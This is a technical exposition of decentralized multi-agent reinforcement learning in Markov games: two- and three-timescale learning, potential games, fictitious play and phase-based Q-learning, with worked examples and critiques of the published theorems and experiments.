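$$\sum_s d_{\tilde\pi}(s)\,\big(\tilde\pi^i(s)-\pi^i(s)\big)\cdot q^i_\pi(s,\cdot) \;\le\; \sum_s d_{\tilde\pi}(s)\,G^i(s).$$

Here the new policies determine the visits. So both lemmas add up the same one-stage gains and differ only in how they weight the states.

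In the common-interest version of the two-state game, suppose each player chooses action 1 with probability 0.7 in both states, and the game is equally likely to start in either state. One player considers always choosing action 1.

| State | One-stage gain | Discounted visits, current policies | Discounted visits, after the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.269 | 0.980 | 0.952 |
| B | 0.660 | 1.020 | 1.048 |
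| Weighted total of gains | | 0.937 | 0.947 |

The switch would raise the player's value by 0.947. If both policies move at full speed, each player adds 0.937 to the rate at which the potential rises, for a total of 1.87 per unit of slow time.

In other games the weights can differ much more. A deviation might be profitable because it leads to a state that the current policies hardly ever reach, and improvements in that state add little to the potential for now. Let $D$ be the largest possible ratio $d_\pi(s)/\mu(s)$ over all policies and states. Since $d_\pi(s)$ is at least $\mu(s)$, one set of visits can exceed another by a factor of at most $D$ in any state. If some player could gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating, it follows that

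$$\frac{d}{dt}\Phi(\mu,\pi) \;\ge\; \frac{\eta\,\varepsilon}{D}.$$

In the two-state example, $D$ is about 2.29, and with $\eta=1$ the inequality guarantees a rise of 0.41, while the actual rise is 1.87. The guarantee is weakest in games with many states. The discounted visits add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so $D$ is at least $1/(1-\gamma)$, and it can be far larger if the starting distribution gives some state little weight.

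The players do not compute $\Phi$ or $D$, which appear only in the proof. The argument still holds with some error, so later work can extend it to games with only an approximate potential function.

### A stronger claim and the theorem that replaced it

In the May 2022 abstract, Maheshwari and colleagues stated that the policies converge to a stationary Nash equilibrium with probability 1. That version used a perturbed Q-function and a smoothed one-stage deviation. In the December 2024 version, they use the algorithm described above and prove less. They claim in the abstract only to characterise the set to which the dynamics converge, although the introduction still contains the older claim. They kept the more modest abstract in an April 2025 revision and published the paper in *IEEE Transactions on Automatic Control* later that year.

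The theorem of December 2024 assumes a Markov potential game, the conditions on states and step sizes, and sufficiently little exploration for a chosen $\varepsilon$. With probability 1 the policies then converge to the set

$$\Lambda_\varepsilon = \Big\{\pi \;:\; \Phi(\mu,\pi)\ge \min_{\pi'\in E_\varepsilon}\Phi(\mu,\pi')\Big\},$$

where $E_\varepsilon$ is the set of $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibria. In words, the potential of the policies ends up no lower than the lowest potential of any $\varepsilon$-equilibrium. The theorem does not put the policies themselves in $E_\varepsilon$.

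We can picture the potential as the height of a landscape in which each point is a pair of policies. For the repeated game with B's shared rewards, the landscape is a square. The corner where both players choose action 1 is a peak of height 3, and the opposite corner is a lower peak of height 1. The other two corners are valleys of height −1. A pass between the peaks has height 1/3, at the point where each player chooses action 1 with probability 1/3. The two peaks and the pass are the only equilibria, and the pass is the lowest of them.

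Even with $\varepsilon = 0$, the set in the theorem therefore contains every point at least as high as the pass. By the reward formula, these are the points where $x$ and $y$ lie on the same side of 1/3, which make up five ninths of the square. For example, if both players choose action 1 with probability 0.7, their expected reward is 1.14, well above the reward of 1/3 at the pass, yet either could gain 0.66 per stage by always choosing action 1. A positive $\varepsilon$ lowers the threshold and enlarges the set.

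In this game, the policies will not settle at a point where the potential can still increase along a slope. The differential inclusion leads to a local maximum of the potential from every starting point except those from which it can reach the saddle point. The theorem is weak here because its proof uses only the value of the potential at the current policies, and the algorithm may do much better than the theorem guarantees.

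The argument cannot simply be sharpened, though, because exploration introduces a small error into the action values. Where some player can gain a lot by changing policy, the error is too small to matter and the potential rises. Among the $\varepsilon$-equilibria the possible gains are small, so the error may outweigh them and make the potential fall. A trajectory can then lose potential inside a region of $\varepsilon$-equilibria, leave the region, regain the potential while the players are far from equilibrium, and re-enter where it started. Maheshwari and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a trajectory may leave the approximate equilibria and return to them, and the proof does not rule out this repeating forever. The argument shows only that the potential cannot fall below its lowest value among the $\varepsilon$-equilibria, since it can decrease only inside that set.

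Two corollaries give convergence to approximate equilibria under additional assumptions. A game with finitely many equilibria illustrates why an extra assumption helps. For small $\varepsilon$, the $\varepsilon$-equilibria form small, separate patches around the equilibria. When the policies move from one patch to another, the potential rises by a definite amount, and it varies too little within the new patch to undo that rise. The policies can therefore move between patches only a limited number of times, and they eventually stay near one equilibrium. However, many games have infinitely many equilibria. For example, if two of a player's actions have identical effects, any way of dividing probability between them gives another equilibrium.

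### Step sizes that must differ

Like Borkar's theorem, this one requires $\beta_n/\alpha_n\to 0$. The paper's example is $\alpha_n = n^{-c_1}$ and $\beta_n = n^{-c_2}$, but it allows $c_1 = c_2$, which makes the ratio always 1. An implementation needs $c_1 < c_2$ to satisfy the stated condition. With equal exponents, the players would respond to estimates that are out of date by an amount the proof does not control.

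### How little exploration the proof allows

The largest gap between theory and practice concerns the exploration probabilities $\theta_i$, which the theory limits strictly. Suppose the $N$ players' exploration probabilities add up to $\Theta$ and rewards lie between 0 and $r$. At any stage, the chance that somebody explores is at most $\Theta$, and exploring once can change the remaining discounted reward by at most $r/(1-\gamma)$. Over all future stages, exploration therefore shifts an action value by at most $r\Theta/(1-\gamma)^2$.

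A player who picks its target from shifted values can lose up to twice that amount in each state. Adding this up over the players and over all discounted visits gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\Phi(\mu,\pi) \;\ge\; \frac{\eta\,\varepsilon}{D} - \frac{2Nr\Theta}{(1-\gamma)^3}$$

outside the $\varepsilon$-equilibria, so the potential is certain to rise if

$$\Theta < \frac{\eta\,\varepsilon\,(1-\gamma)^3}{2NrD}.$$

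Take two players, $r = 1$, $\gamma = 0.9$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.1$, and give $D$ its smallest possible value, which is 10. The total exploration may then be at most

$$\frac{0.1\times 0.1\times 0.001}{2\times 2\times 10} = 2.5\times 10^{-7},$$

or about 2.5 in ten million. The next table varies the discount factor and keeps $D$ at its minimum. Its last column assumes that both players explore equally and have two actions, one of which they take only when exploring.

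| Discount factor | Total exploration allowed | Visits to a state per trial of the unused action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00016 | 26,000 |
| 0.9 | 0.00000025 | 16 million |
| 0.99 | 0.000000000025 | 160 billion |

Such rare trials also delay the separation of the two speeds. The estimate for an action with probability $f$ moves by about $f^{1-c_1}n^{-c_1}$ per visit, and the policy by about $n^{-c_2}$. With $c_1 = 0.6$, $c_2 = 0.9$ and one trial in 16 million visits, the policy, which is meant to be slower, moves faster than the estimate until the state has been visited about four billion times, even though the policy may need to return to that action. If the player explores with probability 0.1 instead, the estimate is already faster after about 54 visits.

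Maheshwari and colleagues use that larger figure, 0.1 for each player, in their simulation of a routing game. Routing games, in which players choose routes and slow one another down through congestion, are a natural test because they often have a potential function. But the experiment lies outside the useful range of the bound. No player can gain more than $r/(1-\gamma)$, so a guarantee with a larger $\varepsilon$ is uninformative. Setting $\varepsilon$ to this maximum, with $\eta = 1$ and the smallest $D$, reduces the condition to $\Theta < (1-\gamma)^3/(2N)$. With exploration of 0.1 per player, two players can satisfy it only if $\gamma$ is below about 0.07, and three or more cannot satisfy it at all. The simulation therefore provides evidence about the algorithm at a practical setting but does not test the theorem.

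Heavier exploration may do little harm because the bound covers the worst case, in which two actions are so close in value that a tiny error changes their order. In the repeated game with B's rewards, action 1 is better whenever the other player chooses it more than a third of the time. If the other player has settled on action 2 and explores with probability 0.1, it chooses action 1 only 5% of the time, so action 2 remains the better reply. Both peaks remain resting points, and the learned policies can converge exactly to either. The lower peak stops being a resting point only when the exploration probability exceeds two thirds.

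Exploring still lowers the players' reward, because they follow the learned policy only part of the time. At the higher peak, each player chooses action 1 with probability 0.95, and their average reward is 2.615 instead of 3. If they stopped exploring to get the full 3, they would lose the new observations that the value estimates depend on.

Independent policy-gradient methods climb the same potential differently. *Provably Fast Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient for Markov Potential Games* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) shows that, given an oracle for exact values, its method reaches an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium in a number of iterations proportional to $1/\varepsilon$. The theorem for the two-timescale method gives no rate.

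## Three learning speeds for zero-sum and common-interest games

A player who sees only its own rewards cannot tell whether the other players are opponents or partners, so it has no basis for choosing between the method that updates state values slowly, which suits zero-sum games, and the one that updates policies slowly, which suits potential games. Donmez, Arslantas and Sayin (2026) combine the two methods in a single rule with three learning speeds, called actor-dual-critic dynamics. Each player has an actor, which is its policy, a fast critic that estimates action values, and a slow critic that estimates state values. Donmez et al. prove that the rule leads to an approximate Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games and in common-interest games with any number of players.

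### The three updates

At stage $k$ a player in state $s$ draws action $a$ from its policy $\pi(s)$, receives the reward $r$ and observes the next state $s'$. The fast critic then updates one action value:

$$\hat q(s,a) \leftarrow \hat q(s,a) + \frac{\alpha_k}{\pi(a\mid s)}\big(r + \gamma\,\hat v(s') - \hat q(s,a)\big).$$

The actor and the slow critic make their updates in every state $z$, including those the game is not visiting:

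$$\pi(z) \leftarrow \pi(z) + \beta_k\big(b_\varepsilon(z) - \pi(z)\big), \qquad \hat v(z) \leftarrow \hat v(z) + \omega_k\big(\pi(z)\cdot\hat q(z,\cdot) - \hat v(z)\big).$$

The target $b_\varepsilon(z)$ gives probability $1-\varepsilon$ to the action with the highest estimate and spreads the remaining $\varepsilon$ evenly over all actions. The step sizes are

$$\alpha_k = (k+1)^{-\rho_q}, \qquad \beta_k = (k+1)^{-\rho_\pi}, \qquad \omega_k = (k+1)^{-1}, \qquad \tfrac12 < \rho_q < \rho_\pi < 1,$$

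so both $\beta_k/\alpha_k$ and $\omega_k/\beta_k$ tend to zero.

| Update | Speed | What looks fixed to it | What it approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action values | fast | everyone's policies and state values | the value of each action against the others' current policies |
| Policy | medium | state values, and so the payoff table of each stage game | an equilibrium of the stage game |
| State values | slow | nothing, but the other two have had time to adjust | the value of that equilibrium |

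At the medium speed, the players in effect use fictitious play in a fixed stage game. Each policy is a weighted average of the player's past responses, from which the player draws its actions. The convergence result therefore applies to the policies actually played, whereas the theorem for the two-speed zero-sum method covers only averages of the policies played.

A player needs no extra information to update its policy in every state at every stage, because it uses only its own tables. This keeps the policy steps equal across states, but the action values change only in the states the game visits. If the game visits a state once in 1,000 stages, with $\rho_q = 0.6$ and $\rho_\pi = 0.95$, the action values there move faster than the policy only after about 370 million stages. Until then, the policy keeps moving towards an action that may look best only because of old observations.

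The fast step has no cap, because constant exploration ensures that the divided steps eventually fall below 1. But with three actions, $\varepsilon = 0.002$ and $\rho_q = 0.6$, the step for a rarely played action can exceed 1 for about the first 200,000 stages, so that action's estimate can overshoot its target.

### Exploration as part of the game

Constant exploration would normally prevent the players from reaching an exact equilibrium. The proof deals with this by writing each policy as

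$$\pi^i = (1-\varepsilon)\,\mu^i + \varepsilon\,u^i,$$

where $u^i$ is uniform random choice and $\mu^i$ is the policy that the player intends. The effective game is a Markov game in which the players choose the intended policies and the environment adds the random actions. Its rewards and transition probabilities are averages over those random actions.

In the common-interest version of state B, where the rewards are 3 and 1 for the two matches and −1 for a mismatch, the effective rewards at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ are 2.615, 0.815 and −0.715. The transitions change in the same way, so an intended match at A leads to B with probability 0.70 instead of 0.75. The effective game keeps the zero-sum or common-interest structure of the original, so the players can reach an exact equilibrium of the effective game while they continue to explore.

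In such an equilibrium, no player gains by changing its intended policy, but a player may still gain by giving up exploration. Let $R$ be the largest absolute value of any expected reward. We can bound how much a player would lose by mixing exploration back into its best exploration-free policy.

1. With probability $\varepsilon$ a random action replaces the intended one. Two rewards differ by at most $2R$, so the expected immediate reward changes by at most $2\varepsilon R$.
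2. The random action may also lead to a different state. Values lie between $-R/(1-\gamma)$ and $R/(1-\gamma)$, so the discounted future reward changes by at most $2\varepsilon\gamma R/(1-\gamma)$. Together the two changes are at most $2\varepsilon R/(1-\gamma)$.
3. The player can incur this loss at every stage, and the discounted weights of all stages add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$.

With probability 1, the Nash gap of the policies played is therefore eventually at most

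$$\frac{2\,\varepsilon R}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

apart from an error that vanishes. The table takes $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $R = 1$. The largest conceivable gain is the difference between the highest and lowest possible values, $2R/(1-\gamma)$.

| Discount factor | Bound on the Nash gap | Largest conceivable gain | Bound as a share of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 4 | 2% |
| 0.9 | 2 | 20 | 10% |
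| 0.99 | 200 | 200 | 100% |

The share is always $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, so the guarantee gives no useful bound unless the players explore with probability less than $1-\gamma$. This restriction is still much milder than that of the potential-game method. To guarantee a gap of 0.1 at $\gamma = 0.9$, each player may explore with probability 0.0005. The earlier condition allowed two players a total exploration probability of only $2.5 \times 10^{-7}$, although it covers potential games in general.

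### Why the zero-sum proof fails for partners

For zero-sum games, the 2026 paper only sketches its argument, which is close to the one by Sayin and colleagues. The argument relies on each zero-sum payoff table having a single equilibrium value, which never changes by more than the largest change in the table's entries.

Common-interest games have neither property. The shared table at B has equilibria worth 3, 1 and 1/3, so "the value of the stage game" is not a well-defined target. The value the players reach can also jump. Suppose both players choose action 2, and this pays −0.99 instead of 1. Neither player gains by switching alone, since a mismatch pays −1. If the payoff falls by 0.02 to −1.01, each player gains by switching alone, and the only remaining equilibrium is worth 3. This change of 0.02 in one entry moves the equilibrium value by about 4, so no contraction argument can work.

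The largest entry of each table would be a well-behaved target because it changes by no more than the entries do, but players who learn independently are not guaranteed to reach it.

### Q-values that almost always rise

In common-interest games, when one player improves its response, everyone gains. Suppose first that all players share one table of global Q-values, know each other's policies and adjust them continuously. For each state and joint action, the target is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state under the current policies. Let $x$ be the minimum, over all states and joint actions, of the target minus the current Q-value. If $x$ is negative, at least one Q-value is above its target and is falling.

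On the slow clock, each Q-value moves towards its target at a rate equal to the distance between them. The targets also move. Falling Q-values can lower a target at a rate of at most $\gamma|x|$, while improvements in the policies can only raise it. When $x$ is negative, it follows that

$$\frac{dx}{dt} \ge -(1-\gamma)\,x, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x(t) \ge -|x(0)|\,e^{-(1-\gamma)t}.$$

From time $t$ onwards, no Q-value can fall by more than $|x(0)|\,e^{-(1-\gamma)t}/(1-\gamma)$ in total. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and $x(0) = -1$, the bound is 2 at the start and 0.16 after five units of slow time.

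The Q-values are quasi-monotonic, meaning that they may fall, but the amount by which they can still fall shrinks to zero over time. A bounded quasi-monotonic sequence must converge, because swinging between two levels forever would require repeated falls of the same size. Unlike in a zero-sum game, the limit depends on how the players learned. Once the Q-values have settled, each state has a fixed common-interest stage game, in which fictitious play leads to an equilibrium.

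The theorem does not establish which equilibrium the players reach. According to *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback* (2026), research on such dynamics has mainly aimed at convergence to a given type of equilibrium.

### Earlier results with observed actions

Lucas Baudin and Rida Laraki had extended fictitious play to common-interest Markov games, but their original method requires players to know the rewards and transition probabilities. *Smooth Fictitious Play in Stochastic Games with Perturbed Payoffs and Unknown Transitions* (Baudin and Laraki, 2022) removes this requirement and lets players see their rewards with noise. Each player uses smoothed best responses, and the frequencies of play converge to a smoothed equilibrium in both zero-sum and common-interest games.

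Baudin and Laraki's players have to see everyone's actions because they calculate the value of each state from the frequencies of those actions, including their own. In the version with known rewards and transitions, partners who start with the same estimates therefore always agree on the state values, and every stage game stays common-interest. Independent learners may disagree on these values, so their stage games may not stay common-interest.

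In *Fictitious Play in Markov Games with Single Controller* (Sayin, Zhang and Ozdaglar, 2022), each player keeps its own Q-table and values each state at the most it could earn there, given its beliefs about how the others play. Partners can therefore value the same state differently. In the shared game at B, suppose one player has chosen action 1 in 70% of past plays and the other in 20%. The first player's best reply is worth 0.6 and the second's is worth 1.8. These values enter the payoff tables of other states, so the partners may end up learning in stage games with different payoffs.

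Sayin, Zhang and Ozdaglar avoid the problem by assuming that a single player controls all transitions. Two players' Q-values differ only because of the next-state values, and players other than the controller do not affect the next state. A player without control therefore ranks its own actions the same way it would using the controller's Q-values. The two-state example does not satisfy this assumption, because at state A the next state depends on whether the two actions match.

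Under this assumption they prove quasi-monotonicity directly for the discrete updates. The interference between simultaneous improvements is proportional to the square of the policy step. These squares have a finite sum, so the interference cannot keep lowering the Q-values. The same rule also converges in zero-sum games, so it is an early example of a single fictitious-play rule for both classes. However, the players know the model and act in every state's stage game at every stage, so the rule is closer to a computation than to real play.

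*On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play in Stochastic Games* (Sayin, 2022) relaxes the assumption about control by allowing a different player to control the transitions in each state. The rewards can be opposed in some states and identical in others, and players can have different discount factors. The players divide time into rounds of 1, 2, 3 and more stages and treat each round as a finite game. They keep separate beliefs for each number of stages remaining, so what they learn about the last stage of one round carries over to the last stage of the next. They still need to observe one another's actions.

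Actor-dual-critic dynamics need neither observed actions nor a single controller. The main difference is that the slow critic uses the value of the player's current policy, $\pi\cdot\hat q$, instead of the value of its best reply. Suppose the frequencies of 70% and 20% in the example are the two players' current policies. If their action values are accurate, both players value B's immediate game at 0.04, because both are evaluating the same pair of policies. Their state values still differ while the action values contain errors, so the proof has to show that these differences shrink quickly enough.

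| Method | Others' actions | Transition probabilities | Common-interest games covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baudin and Laraki, smooth version | seen | unknown | every state stays reachable, whatever the players do |
| Sayin, Zhang and Ozdaglar | seen | known | one player controls all transitions |
| Actor-dual-critic dynamics | unseen | unknown | every state can follow every other in one step |

### Conditions on the game and the step sizes

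The theorem requires $p(s'\mid s,a) > 0$ for all states $s$ and $s'$ and every joint action $a$. The two-state example satisfies this condition, but a game in which a robot moves one square at a time across a grid does not, since the robot cannot reach a distant square in one step. A weaker condition would probably be enough in zero-sum games, as it was for the two-speed method, but it is not known whether one would be enough in common-interest games.

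The common-interest case also needs two further conditions on the exponents:

$$\rho_\pi \ge \tfrac32\,\rho_q, \qquad \rho_q + \rho_\pi > \tfrac32.$$

The first condition makes the policies change slowly enough that the action values lag behind them by no more than the error from noise. The second limits the total harm from error in the action values. The proof bounds this error by a constant times $k^{-(\rho_q-0.5)}$, and at each stage the players use these values to move their policies by about $k^{-\rho_\pi}$. The harm per stage is the product of the two, and its sum over all stages is finite only if $\rho_q - 0.5 + \rho_\pi > 1$.

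Together, the conditions require $\rho_\pi > 0.9$. The state-value step, $k^{-1}$, therefore shrinks only slightly faster than the policy step and takes more than ten billion stages to fall to a tenth of the policy step's size.

High discount factors may require a stricter condition. According to the proof, the mismatch between the players' Q-tables shrinks like $1/k$, but the inequality used there gives only $k^{-(1-\gamma)}$ or $k^{-(\rho_q-0.5)}$, whichever is slower. The argument still works at this slower rate if the policy exponent $\rho_\pi$ is also greater than $\gamma$. The stated conditions already ensure this for $\gamma$ up to 0.9, but for $\gamma = 0.99$, $\rho_\pi$ would have to lie between 0.99 and 1. A finer analysis might avoid the restriction, because a mismatch that is the same for all actions does not affect any player's choice.

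### The experiments and their actual speeds

The experiments used randomly generated games with three states, three actions per player, rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.8. The zero-sum games had two players and the common-interest games three. Each run lasted ten million stages, and the results are averages over ten runs. With $\varepsilon = 0.002$, the theorem's bound on the Nash gap is

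$$\frac{2\times 0.002\times 1}{(1-0.8)^2} = 0.1,$$

compared with a largest possible value of 5. The average gap fell below 0.1 in both classes.

The dynamics performed about as well as the specialised methods of Sayin and colleagues in the zero-sum games and Maheshwari and colleagues in the common-interest games. The zero-sum results are not fully comparable because the method of Sayin and colleagues has no separate policy, so its gap refers to average play. Its action-value step size also shrank like $k^{-0.95}$ instead of $k^{-0.6}$.

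The three speeds in these runs were not in the order the theorem assumes. The exponents were $\rho_q = 0.6$ and $\rho_\pi = 0.95$, which satisfy all the stated conditions, but the state-value step was $10/(k+1)$, capped at 1, instead of $1/(k+1)$.

| Stage | Action-value step | Policy step | State-value step in the theorem | State-value step in the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.0014 | 0.0010 | 0.010 |
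| 10 million | 0.000063 | 0.00000022 | 0.00000010 | 0.0000010 |

The state values are meant to learn slowly, but when the runs ended their steps were still about 4.5 times as large as the policies', and would not become smaller than the policies' until about stage $10^{20}$. The factor of 10 in the state values' step size helps in practice by countering the slow decay of value errors already seen in the two-speed zero-sum method. At this discount factor, steps of $1/k$ make errors decay as $k^{-0.2}$, which could leave 4% of an initial error after ten million stages, while steps of $10/k$ make them decay as $k^{-2}$.

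The players therefore updated their action values fastest, their state values more slowly and their policies slowest. This is essentially the order used in the potential-game method, so the good results in common-interest games are not surprising. The zero-sum results are more interesting, because the proofs for this order cover only sufficiently impatient players there. The runs suggest that it can also work at a discount factor of 0.8, at least in small random games, but they do not test the three-speed argument.

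## Holding policies fixed while values are learned

The methods so far use step sizes to separate the learning speeds, which can take billions of plays. A cruder approach is to hold every policy fixed for thousands of stages while the players learn action values, before letting them revise their policies. Leslie wanted to avoid this kind of nested loop, but it gives each player a nearly ideal learning problem because the other players' policies don't change while it learns.

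Foster and Young's regret testing already used phases of fixed policies in repeated games. Arslan and Yüksel extended this approach to Markov games, where the value of an action also depends on the states that follow. In their method, each player runs ordinary Q-learning within a phase.

### The algorithm phase by phase

Each player keeps a Q-table and a baseline policy, which assigns one action to every state. The player's settings are an experimentation probability $\rho$, a tolerance $\delta$ and an inertia $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. A phase lasts $T$ stages and goes as follows.

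1. At each stage, take the baseline action with probability $1-\rho$. Otherwise choose an action uniformly at random.
2. Update the Q-table by the standard Q-learning rule, with a step size that depends on how often the player has taken this action in this state during the current phase.
3. At the end of the phase, list every deterministic policy whose action in each state has an estimate within $\delta$ of the highest.
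4. If the baseline policy is on the list, keep it.
5. If it is not, keep it anyway with probability $\lambda$. Otherwise switch to a policy drawn at random from the list.
6. Reset the Q-table to any values in a fixed bounded range, and start the next phase.

During a phase, the player faces a fixed MDP, and Q-learning finds its optimal values. A player who switches policies therefore adopts a full best response, whereas in Maheshwari and colleagues' method the player only moves towards its best one-stage deviation.

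The tolerance $\delta$ allows for noise in the estimates. Let $\bar\delta$ be the smallest non-zero difference between the optimal values of two actions in the same state, over all players, states and deterministic policies of the others. If $\delta$ is less than $\bar\delta$ and every estimate is within $\frac{1}{2}\min\{\delta,\bar\delta-\delta\}$ of its correct value, the list contains exactly the best responses. In the common-interest version of the two-state game, $\bar\delta$ is 2, so with $\delta=1$ the estimates only need to be accurate to within 0.5.

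Part of this error comes from the other player's experiments, which change the MDP slightly. Arslan and Yüksel's proof bounds this part by $4\rho$ in this game, so any $\rho$ below 0.125 leaves some room for error from noise. Experiments this frequent are harmless because there are only finitely many deterministic policies, and a small error in the values does not change which of them are best. But the players don't know $\bar\delta$, so they cannot check that their own settings are small enough.

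### Best-reply paths and inertia

Suppose that in the same game one player's baseline is to play action 1 in both states and the other's is to play action 2 in both. Each player's best reply is to copy the other's policy, so if both switch to their best replies after every phase, they keep swapping policies, just as the players who switched completely did in the repeated game with B's rewards.

Inertia breaks the cycle because in each phase there is a probability of $2\lambda(1-\lambda)$ that exactly one player switches, and the two policies then match, which is an equilibrium. With $\lambda=0.5$ this takes two phases on average, and the chance that the players are still out of equilibrium after ten phases is about one in a thousand. It takes 5.6 phases on average with $\lambda=0.9$, because the players often both keep their policies, and just as long with $\lambda=0.1$, because they often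 both switch.

The same argument works whenever players can reach an equilibrium by switching to best responses one at a time. A strict best reply is a deterministic best response that improves on the player's current policy from at least one state. Arslan and Yüksel call a game weakly acyclic if, from every deterministic joint policy, some sequence of strict best replies by one player at a time ends at a deterministic equilibrium. Every Markov potential game is weakly acyclic, since each strict best reply raises the potential and there are only finitely many deterministic policies. A weakly acyclic game may also contain cycles of strict best replies, as long as some other sequence of them leads from each cycle to an equilibrium.

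From any joint policy, the players can reach an equilibrium in at most $L$ switches. Suppose the estimates are accurate. Then, with probability at least some $p>0$, the players make the switches on a shortest path to equilibrium, and no others, over the next $L$ phases. Once they reach an equilibrium, every baseline policy passes the check and nobody switches. The probability that they have not reached an equilibrium after $nL$ phases is therefore at most $(1-p)^n$.

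Because their estimates contain errors, the players sometimes leave an equilibrium by mistake, so the share of phases they spend at one depends on how often they enter and leave. If at least one player's estimates are too inaccurate in 1% of phases, the players in the example leave an equilibrium with probability at most 0.01 per phase and enter one with probability at least 0.495. In the long run they spend at least 98% of phases at an equilibrium.

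Arslan and Yüksel prove three versions of this result for weakly acyclic games, under the weaker reachability condition and with $\delta$ and $\rho$ small enough.

- If all phases are long enough, the baseline policies are an equilibrium with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ in every sufficiently late phase.
- If the phase lengths tend to infinity, this probability tends to 1.
- If the phase lengths grow fast enough, the baseline policies converge to an equilibrium with probability 1.

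The equilibrium is exact, although the players keep experimenting around it. The proof uses only the convergence of single-agent Q-learning and a count of paths, with no differential equation. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Games* (2021) later gave finite-sample bounds for the algorithm.

In a second version of the algorithm, each player tests one randomly chosen policy per phase against its baseline policy, using a separate Q-table for each of the two. The player switches, again with inertia, if the test policy is better, even if it is not the best. This version covers a strictly larger class of games, because a better reply that is not the best can lead out of a cycle of best replies.

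### A repeated prisoner's dilemma

Arslan and Yüksel tested the first algorithm on a prisoner's dilemma in which the state records, with some probability of error, whether both players cooperated at the previous stage. Each player receives 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 2 and the cooperator receives −1. Always defecting is an equilibrium. If the players are patient and errors are rare, there is a second equilibrium in which they cooperate whenever the state indicates that both cooperated at the previous stage.

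The players used $\rho=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.5$, and made 1,000 policy updates starting from each of the 16 deterministic joint policies. Arslan and Yüksel also ran the ideal process, in which players know their best replies exactly.

| Stages per phase | Phases at an equilibrium | Phases in agreement with the ideal process |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 13% |
| 50 | 78% | 62% |
| 100 | 93% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 99.4% | 69% |
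| 10,000 | 99.8% | 77% |
| 50,000 | 99.8% | 97% |

In this small game, 100 stages per phase are enough for most purposes. The last column suggests that noise continues to affect which equilibrium the players reach long after it stops preventing them from reaching one.

The stated error probability of 0.3 does not fit these figures. If $e$ is the error probability, the cooperative state is worth $1/(1-\gamma(1-2e))$ more than the other. A defector gains 1 immediately but makes the cooperative state less likely by $1-2e$, so cooperation is an equilibrium only if $\gamma(1-2e)\ge\tfrac12$, which requires $e<0.25$. With $e=0.3$ the game would have only one deterministic equilibrium, so the learners could hardly have disagreed with the ideal process in 23% of phases while spending 99.8% of phases at an equilibrium.

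### Matching pennies and other games without a path

With deterministic baselines, the algorithm fails in most zero-sum games. In matching pennies, exactly one player wants to switch in each of the four deterministic joint policies, so the players cycle through all four. Inertia only slows the cycle, which takes eight phases on average with $\lambda=0.5$. The zero-sum two-state game has the same problem in both states, where the equilibrium policies are mixed. Longer phases do not help, since the players are already following their best replies correctly. The algorithm can succeed only in zero-sum games with a deterministic equilibrium and a path to it.

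A repeated game in *Satisficing Paths to Equilibrium, Generalized Weakly Acyclic Games, and Learning* (Yongacoglu, Hickey and colleagues, 2024) shows that having a deterministic equilibrium is not enough. Each cell gives Row's reward, then Column's.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 9, 9 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Middle | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

Top and Left form an excellent equilibrium, but players who start at Middle and Centre never reach it by playing best replies. They cycle through the four cells at the bottom right, where one player always wants to switch and the other does not.

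Yongacoglu and colleagues propose that a player should keep its action if it is best-responding and otherwise choose an action at random. At Middle and Centre, Column is not best-responding and may try Left. Both players then receive 0, Row is no longer best-responding either, and the next random revision can take them to Top and Left. In a two-player game, this process always reaches a deterministic equilibrium if the game has one where at least one player's action is its only best reply. The same idea works for Markov games if we treat whole deterministic policies as actions. *Satisficing Paths and Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021) applies it to randomised policies in symmetric games, where the players reach approximate equilibria.

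### Doing without a shared clock

All players in Arslan and Yüksel's algorithm begin and end their phases together. This is a form of coordination, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that players need not know about one another. Somebody has to set the common schedule, even if the players exchange no messages during play.

If each player chooses its own schedule, others may change their policies in the middle of its phase. Its Q-table then mixes observations from several environments and may not describe the current one. *Unsynchronized Decentralized Q-Learning* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2023) shows that the algorithm can still work with modifications. The main change is that the learning rate $\alpha$ stays constant instead of shrinking during each phase. The players also carry their Q-tables over from one phase to the next.

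With a constant learning rate $\alpha$, the weight of a player's old estimate for an action falls to $(1-\alpha)^n$ after $n$ further trials of that action. In the paper's simulation, where $\alpha=0.08$, a player at equilibrium tries the otherwise unused action in the less common state about 45 times in 5,000 stages, which reduces the weight of the old estimate to 2%. If the player instead averaged all its observations equally, 45 outdated trials would still have half the weight after 45 new ones. However, a constant rate also leaves permanent noise in the estimates. By the formula for a constant step size, the error variance for an immediate reward settles at about 4% of the variance of a single observation.

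Inertia also limits how often players disturb one another. The proof assumes that every phase of every player lasts between $T$ and $RT$ stages, for some fixed ratio $R$. With $N$ players, the opportunities to revise then fall into bursts, and each player has between one and $R+1$ opportunities per burst. After each burst, nobody can revise for at least $T/N$ stages, which gives the players time to correct their estimates. With positive probability, exactly one player switches during a burst and the others keep their policies through inertia, so the joint policy advances one step along a best-reply path. At an equilibrium, players with accurate estimates do not switch, so they no longer disturb one another.

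The theorem states that, for any $\varepsilon>0$, the baseline policies in a weakly acyclic game are an equilibrium with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ at every sufficiently late stage, provided the learning rates are small enough and $T$ is large enough for those rates and for $R$. This guarantee is weaker than the strongest result for synchronised phases, because the permanent noise can always drive the players out of an equilibrium. The players no longer need a common clock, but they still need some coordination, since their phases must be of roughly comparable length and the shortest must be long enough for every player's learning rate.

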